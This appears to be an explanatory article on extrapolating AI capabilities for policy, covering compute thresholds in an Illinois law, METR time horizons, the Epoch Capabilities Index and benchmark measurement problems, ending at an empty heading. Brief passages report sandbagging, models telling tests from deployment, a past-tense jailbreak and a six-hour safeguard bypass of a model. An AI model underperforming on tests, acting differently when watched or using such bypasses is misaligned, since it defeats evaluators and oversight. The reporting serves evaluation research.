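# Extrapolating from current AI systems to future capabilities for policy analysis

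## What the method is and where policy analysts use it

Extrapolation from current AI systems is a way to estimate what later systems will be able to do. An analyst measures existing systems, works out how the measurements have changed over time, and extends the pattern to a future date. Policy analysts need a method like this because an AI rule often takes effect a year or more after it is drafted, and many of the models it will govern do not exist when legislators vote on it.

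In a recent case, the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2028. From then, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a developer of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework with thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose catastrophic risk, and must hire independent auditors every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company that first meets these criteria after that date has 90 days before the audit duty starts.

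A frontier model is usually defined as one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is too loose for a statute, so the Illinois Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10²⁶. The legislature fixed that number in 2026, but which models it covers in 2028 will depend on how much compute developers use and how efficient training becomes. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training is also becoming more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites studies that estimate a gain of about threefold a year, though it could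 be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take a ninth as many in 2028, well below the threshold. The Act may therefore cover many more developers and still miss models as capable as those its drafters meant to cover.

### The chain of inference

The method consists of five inferences. The analyst uses recorded trials to infer a test result, the test result to infer what the current system can do, the abilities of successive systems to infer a trend, the trend to infer what a later system will be able to do, and that ability to infer a consequence for policy. Each inference relies on the one before it, so an early mistake carries through to the conclusion about policy.

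*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, moves from measurement to policy conclusion in a few paragraphs. METR, a non-profit research organisation, times human experts on software tasks and records how often AI models complete the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. When Fox wrote, in early 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, and time horizons had doubled about every seven months. Fox extended this trend to estimate when models would complete tasks that take a person a week (2028), a month (2029) and a year (2031), and concluded that no government was prepared. The dates depend on how a week is defined. Fox's are consistent with a calendar week of 168 hours, but with a working week of 40 hours, the same starting point and doubling time put week-long tasks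 in early 2027, more than a year sooner.

A test result can mislead even before anyone extrapolates from it. Scores vary with the particular examples and the prompt, and many models may have trained on the questions in the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems). The tested system may also differ from the one people can use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

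Inferring an ability from a test result raises the problem of construct validity, i.e. whether the test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Tests can also understate an ability. A capability is what a system can do when its users set it up and prompt it to do its best. Researchers call the work of bringing out that best elicitation, and it takes prompting, tools, further training and computing power. Testers who do too little of it will record less than the system can do. In some experiments models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

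Extrapolating a trend requires a measure that keeps distinguishing good systems from better ones. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, did this for about three years, as scores rose from around 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that many frontier models have since clustered in the high 80s. An analyst who fitted a line to MMLU scores from 2023 onwards would find almost no progress, even though scores on harder tests kept rising during that period.

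Projecting the trend onto a later system assumes that the trend will continue. Fox reads the METR data as showing a break during 2024, when developers introduced models that work through problems step by step and the doubling time fell to about three and a half months. A line fitted only to the earlier points would not have predicted this change. Individual abilities can also improve less smoothly than averages. For example, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work in steps. Projecting a broad average is therefore arguably safer than projecting that a specific ability will arrive by a given month.

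An ability matters for policy when somebody uses it, and the delay between its first appearance and its use varies a good deal. Bengio and colleagues put the time for coding assistants to spread widely among software developers at one to four years. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. The delay matters little for some rules. The Illinois framework, for example, must cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, so the relevant date is when the ability first exists.

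### Three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence analysts use in this chain comes from systems already in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Such observations help show a system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it can do. They come from the setting regulators care about, but they come late, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone publishes the study.

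Extrapolation in the strict sense projects trends in scale and scores. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that the same growth until 2030 would mean roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. Elsewhere they say 125-fold growth by 2030 is possible without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Fivefold annual growth gives a factor of 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so readers need to know the starting year before using either number. Analysts predict performance from compute using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute. These relations have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

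Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system do something harmful or forbidden. For example, researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A successful attack shows that the system can produce the output at least once. A failed attack shows much less, because another prompt might have worked. This also makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Each result describes one system on one occasion, so it is evidence of a trend only if testers repeat the same attack, with the same effort, on successive models.

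### Other ways of forecasting

In a review, Sarma and colleagues compare the main methods of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the prose and the authors checked it, so the review is useful mainly as a guide to other people's research.

Expert surveys collect researchers' beliefs about future AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For a similar-sounding question in the same survey, about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 69 years later, in 2116. Surveys have an advantage over fitted curves because researchers can take account of things that no published metric records. Forecasts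 on platforms that pool many people's predictions change faster than survey results. On one such platform, Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the definition of AGI used there is less demanding than many others.

Compute-centric models are closer to extrapolation. They project the growth of computing power until it reaches an anchor, typically an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, gave a median of around 2050. Later analyses that use models of this type with updated trends give about 2030. The anchor is the weak part because estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude.

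Scenario writers describe several futures instead of giving a single estimate, so that planners can check whether a policy would still work in each one. Sarma and colleagues consider narrative methods especially useful for qualitative breaks from trend. Extrapolation misses these breaks, so the two methods complement each other.

Economic models instead forecast output, productivity and employment, which can lag far behind technical ability. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, continued scaling laws as medium, and economic impact forecasts and specific AGI dates as low. These ratings reflect how consistent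 and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been.

The review's two main objections to trend extrapolation are that it cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus, and that a benchmark loses its value once developers optimise for it. These objections are severe for forecasts of the arrival of AGI, which has no past cases. An analyst forecasting model scores two years ahead is better placed, because the trend has less time to break (although 2024 shows that a year can be enough) and the result comes soon enough to correct the method. A shorter forecast does not reduce the problem of developers optimising for the benchmark.

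### Use in official reports

Governments have used this method since at least 2023, when the UK Government Office for Science surveyed what frontier models might become, in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The Office consulted more than 50 experts and said the report was not a statement of government policy. It wrote that the record of larger models performing better "provides some basis" for predicting future capabilities, but called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that relies on assumptions about the future and often over- or underestimates technological progress.

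The Office then extrapolated without giving numbers. It called it almost certain that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers kept their access to data, compute, funding and skills, but it declined to say which capabilities would come when. It listed possible capabilities, including more complex mathematics, better planning, greater autonomy, and the ability to tell a test from real use. Several have since appeared. In 2023 the Office described AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, as frequently stuck in a loop. By the end of 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from deployment. The Office was right about the direction of progress, but without dates or quantities its list can't be scored as a forecast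 and could have offered little help to a legislator choosing a threshold.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues extrapolate from the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete about 80% of the time. They report that this length is 30 minutes and doubles every seven months, and project that it will reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues. They add that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and that the test tasks leave out features of real projects such as incomplete information. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work.

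The measurements behind such projections go out of date quickly. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and it gives 2.5 hours as the longest task that systems completed half the time. Fox, writing within a few months of that date, gave 12 hours for the same measure. At one doubling every seven months, an increase of that size would take about 16 months. Part of the gap may be noise, since Fox warns that METR's tasks are nearly too short to measure the newest models. The 12-hour figure also does not refute the official projection, which is for an 80% success rate, where time horizons are shorter. But an analyst who cited 2.5 hours as the state of the art in a briefing would have been out of date by the spring of 2026.

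Bengio and colleagues name "unreliable measurement tools" among the key challenges for policymakers who have to forecast capabilities. A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. They call this an evaluation gap, meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Even if researchers could easily predict benchmark scores, they argue, real-world effects would remain highly uncertain because the relation between the two is poorly understood. They therefore propose monitoring evaluations on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation, and the appearance of qualitatively new capabilities.

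## Choosing a quantity that can be forecast

When a minister asks whether AI will soon be able to run cyberattacks, an analyst has to specify a population of tasks, a success rate, a computing budget and a date before forecasting an answer. On one reading of the question, the answer was already yes by the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes an estimate that the simulation would take an expert 20 hours. On a stricter reading, in which a model must break into unfamiliar and well-defended networks almost every time, this result leaves the question largely open.

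The population of tasks matters because a cyberattack takes several skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a system and then build an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, looks at about fifteen cyber benchmarks and finds that they mostly measure exploit building. An analyst who extrapolates those scores learns little about how well models will find weaknesses. Targets also differ. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by the security firm Irregular, points out that attacking a web application with no inside knowledge is very different from attacking a workstation with known software inside a network.

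The right success rate depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts unnoticed has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the defenders shut the attacker out after one failure, the chance stays at 10%. The forecast also needs to specify a budget, because a model often does better with more attempts or more computation per attempt. An analyst can fix the budget in computation or in money, but if prices fall, the same money buys more computation each year. Finally, the forecast needs to say which event its date refers to, such as a model's release or the publication of a test result.

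With illustrative numbers, the minister's question might become whether, by 31 December 2027, an independent tester will have reported a model that completes at least half of its attempts on 30 newly built network simulations, without human help, with its safeguards switched off, and for no more than $1,000 an attempt. Each simulation would be estimated to take an expert 20 hours. The safeguards are switched off because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and because safeguards can fail. AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the board. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that AISI could not properly verify the final version.

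### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out in one equation what an analyst has to hold fixed before reading a change in scores as a change in ability. In words, it is:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

The ability belongs to a particular model on a particular date. The function h, which turns ability into a score, differs between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. The protocol covers the prompts and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the budget is the computation the model may use during the test, and the judge is the person or system that marks the answers. Costa does not estimate h. The equation lists the things a score depends on, to show that a score can rise while ability stays the same.

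Researchers compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* adds that the effect is stronger on complex tests of agents. An analyst who took an older model's score from one library and a newer model's from another could mistake a six-point difference caused by configuration for progress. Costa also cites a study in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model judged them.

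A dated forecast needs three further things: a target, a variable along which progress runs (usually time or training compute), and a rule for deciding when a system has crossed the threshold. Costa puts five questions to the evidence behind any such forecast:

1. Does the analyst state what the test should measure, and for which population?
2. Do enough systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome?
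3. Has someone worked out how scores on successive versions of a benchmark relate, or has the analyst simply joined them end to end?
4. Does the record include the protocol and the computing budget?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source, and for whether anyone has replicated them?

### An audit of the public record

Costa applied these questions to 62 AI systems, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. He had planned to forecast capability milestones but found that the data would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

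The worst gap concerns the second question. An analyst who wants to predict time horizons from training compute needs systems with both figures, and only seven of the 62 have them. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026. The gaps depend on what developers choose to disclose, so an analyst cannot treat them as random. More open-weight releases would help only if METR, or someone using its tasks, tested them.

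The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks or its timing of human experts contain a systematic error, most of the record shares it. The 52 results are probably two per system, since Costa lists both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for 26 systems. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58% (26 of 45).

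Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new values to the old ones has a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. An analyst who used old values for early models and new values for later ones would get a growth rate that matches neither version.

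Seven systems are too few for the exact figure to be reliable. The interval nearly includes 1, the method treats the old measurements as free of error, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The paper is a preprint by a single author. He selected the 62 systems partly because they had the records his original analysis needed, so his percentages may not hold for AI systems in general. The shortage of systems with both compute and time-horizon data is the finding least likely to depend on the selection, because it follows from two easily checked facts: developers of closed models now rarely publish their compute, and METR has mostly tested closed models.

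### Candidate measures

A score on a single benchmark is the simplest quantity to forecast, but often the first to stop being useful. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning they stop distinguishing between the best models, as MMLU did. Policy analysts usually need to look that far ahead, so a benchmark chosen today may be saturated by the date they are forecasting. This is already happening in cybersecurity, where, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models solve a growing share of the established tasks and testers find it harder to tell how capable the strongest models are.

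Training a model on the test questions, known as contamination, makes its scores too high. The risk is greatest when test makers recycle old material, and Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* finds that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams. That figure shows how widespread the risk is, but not how many points contamination adds to a typical score. Mistakes in the questions can lower scores. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch's corrections to this mathematics benchmark raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same.

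Combined indices postpone saturation by pooling many benchmarks, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models score near the maximum on easier ones. Measures based on human time, such as METR's time horizon, use a unit that policymakers can understand, although METR's figure depends on which people it timed and on which tasks.

Uplift is how much better or faster people perform with an AI system than without it. For the cyber question, a researcher could give half of a group of novices access to a model and compare how many in each half break into a test network. This comes closer to the policy concern than any benchmark does, but each trial takes time and people, so it is hard to run enough of them to show a trend.

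Field outcomes are closer still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and treated it as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. But disclosures also rise when more people look for or report vulnerabilities. Costa describes field outcomes as strong evidence about the real world that is hard to attribute to one model. He concludes that forecasters need several measures, each with a stated role, and should not average them into a single score for general intelligence.

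### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known combined index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch cannot simply average the results. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

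expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
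|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well and saturates sooner. The formula can also be used to estimate a new model's ECI from its scores. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML has an ECI of about 150 on both tests. If it scored 72% and 49%, the estimate would be 150 from ARC-AGI alone and 145 from WeirdML alone. The combined estimate would fall between them, and nearer to 150 if the two tests are equally noisy, because ARC-AGI scores rise faster with ECI and so give more information about capability.

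Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding ten to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The estimate does not use release dates or training compute, so a trend in the ECI over time is not a result of assuming one.

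The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with funding from Google DeepMind, accept that this is false but defend it as useful. Their scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores four abilities separately, and puts models ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge but still behind human experts on fluid intelligence. Whether AI has reached expert level therefore depends on the ability in question. For the cyber question, Epoch AI has a separate index that includes security benchmarks from outside the general ECI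 (*Domain-specific ECI*).

ECI values also change after publication, because each new result alters the joint estimate. A forecast of the ECI therefore needs a rule for revisions. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* settles on the latest official scores at the end of the year, but if the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who resolves the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. The rival index from Artificial Analysis has also been revised, moving to its fifth version in October 2026, as the newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI #192*.

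### Do any of these measures have equal units?

Statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" need a scale with equal units, like Celsius, where the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that the ECI has equal units in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. There is a strong argument that neither the ECI nor any other current measure of AI ability has equal units.

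The argument depends on the difference between what a test records and what people want to know. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Some measures have exact units for what they record. Chess-style ratings measure the odds of winning, and time horizons are in minutes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed it as a gauge for pacing AI development. But none of these units measures general ability, just as running 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better footballer. In the ECI, the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope, and a different curve would space the models differently.

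When Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the rises from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 each multiply the time horizon by about four, so the later rise is about four times as large in minutes, although the two are equal in ECI points. Rewriting the ECI formula in terms of time horizons would not change the benchmark scores it predicts, so an analyst cannot tell from the scores which scale has equal steps. If equal gains in minutes were equal gains in capability, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimates at 293 and 719 minutes, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which is an odd conclusion.

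Costa's data also support this. He compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, to test whether the newer test stretches the differences between them. With the scores on a logit scale, which corresponds to the ECI's curve, the slope was 0.976, which means almost no stretching. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms.

This problem affects a prominent claim by Ho and colleagues, who found that capability growth nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, much like the break that Fox saw in METR's time horizons. Developers introduced reasoning models at about the time that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared. If the new tests spread those models further apart than older tests would have, both measures could show an acceleration that is partly an artefact. The ECI's fitted slopes correct for this only if the assumption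 about the curve holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks four measures, but Epoch AI acknowledges a shortage of long-running benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Agreement among the four measures is therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Forecasting is still possible despite these problems. Suppose that a model's time horizon was one hour, then two, then four in successive years, and that a policy depends on when it reaches 16 hours. An analyst who assumes constant doubling would expect this in two more years, while one who fits a straight line to the hours would expect it in about eight. The analyst can choose between these scales without knowing the true units of ability. A straight line through the first two values predicts three hours for the third year, while doubling predicts four, which was the actual value. Three points are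 too few to rely on, but it is sound to choose the scale on which past progress has been most regular and check it against data held back from the fit. The argument about units is a good objection to claims about how fast ability in general is growing, but a much weaker objection to forecasts of a named quantity in its own units.

### When an ordering is enough

Many policy questions only require knowing which of two systems is more capable. AI companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a cyber threshold as the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. To apply such a threshold, a company needs to know whether a model is above or below it, not by how much. A ranking is also enough to measure the gap between developers in time. DeepSeek described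 its V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier. To check this, an analyst needs only the date on which the leading models first reached V4's level, and the resulting gap is in months, which are equal units.

A ranking of models can still be uncertain. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (plausible range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), which hardly establishes which is better. Indices can also disagree. *AI #195*, by Zvi, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. Faulty questions left FrontierMath's rankings broadly intact, but Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that such questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

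Other questions depend on the size of a change, such as whether progress is accelerating, whether an agreement to slow it is working, or how much ability ten times more compute would add. A government asking these questions should use units that are meaningful by themselves, such as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, the cost of a completed attack or the number of hours an expert saves. The minister's rewritten question about cyberattacks is whether a success rate has passed one half, so answering it requires only an ordering. To tell the minister how much to spend on defence, the analyst would have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and what each would cost. Neither an ECI score nor a ranking of models contains that information.

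## Measuring the length of task an AI system can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to METR's post of the same title (2025), METR chose to measure length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step, and because the time a task took a human expert strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

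A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and it is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A batch of short tasks also does not count as one long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its time-horizon values, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

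### From timed tasks to success rates

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions (for example, to implement a function or train a classifier), a place to submit the answer, and a program that scores it.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, report that each task typically had about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than the two and a half an ordinary mean would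 give. For about 66 tasks (29%), METR had no usable timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

According to METR, 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for only five of those. If the other 26 are among the 66 tasks with estimated times, METR relies on estimates for 84% of the long tasks but only about a fifth of the shorter ones. Long tasks separate the best current models from one another, so the time horizons that matter most for policy depend heavily on experts' estimates of how long those tasks would take a person.

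To test a model, METR first tries it on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a value, so the highest point on its chart may not belong to the most capable model on the market.

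### The success curve

METR fits a curve to each model's results to relate success to task length. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, a sets the overall level of success, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b). The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/b) times as long as the 80% horizon.

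Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, like Claude Opus 4.6, and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The first is 10.3 times the second, which is 3.36 doublings, so b is 1.386 / 3.36, or about 0.41. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds there are −0.41 × 1.74, or about −0.72, which gives a success rate of 33%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

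| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 160 hours | 18% |

Near the middle of the curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. A model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore complete one in three tasks that take a full working week, yet fail one in five that take little more than an hour. Attackers can often tolerate failure, so an analyst worried about them should look well beyond the 50% horizon, while one assessing unsupervised use in a hospital should look well below it. The formula puts this model's 99% horizon at about 19 seconds, but that number is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

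A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length succeeds consistently on some of them, fails consistently on others, and varies from one attempt to the next on the rest. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The share would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length.

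The earlier calculation, in which an attacker with a 10% success rate reached 88% after 20 attempts, assumed that the attempts were independent. If cyberattacks resemble METR's tasks, an attacker who makes all 20 attempts on the same target will have a lower than 88% chance of success. One who tries 20 different targets may come closer to 88%.

### What a tenfold rise means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which never falls but can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. They used the same f for every system. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the results of the systems that attempted it, much as the ECI does for benchmarks. This version accounts for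 similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs of the same task.

A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on data held back from the fit. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the curve did better on average than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could be noise. The fits are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis barely changes the most recent values it covers.

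The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI system. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

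A result from Nguyen and Fithian suggests that METR's chart does not exaggerate the progress made while horizons were passing through this range. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. Their explanation is that METR's fit uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range does little to distort the estimate of ability.

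The published time for a model in this range, such as about four minutes for GPT-4, may therefore be wrong but still place the model correctly relative to others. Treating equal distances on the chart as equal gains in ability still depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, as it does with the ECI.

### Revisions to the published values

METR published three different time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in less than three months, although the model had not changed. The first, in December 2025, was 289 minutes. METR raised it to 320 minutes in January 2026 and lowered it to 293 in a March correction.

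The January revision came from new tasks and new testing software. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so estimated growth since 2023 became faster. This is also why Costa found a slope above 1 when he compared the two versions.

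On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fit from becoming too large. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. Even a small penalty can have a large effect on the estimate for a strong model. If the penalty makes b too small, the curve is too flat, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a model that succeeds on most of the suite. For example, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 10.4 hours if b is 0.41, but 12.5 hours if b is 0.38. An analyst who quotes a time horizon should therefore also give the version of the suite and the date of the estimate.

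### The ceiling of the suite

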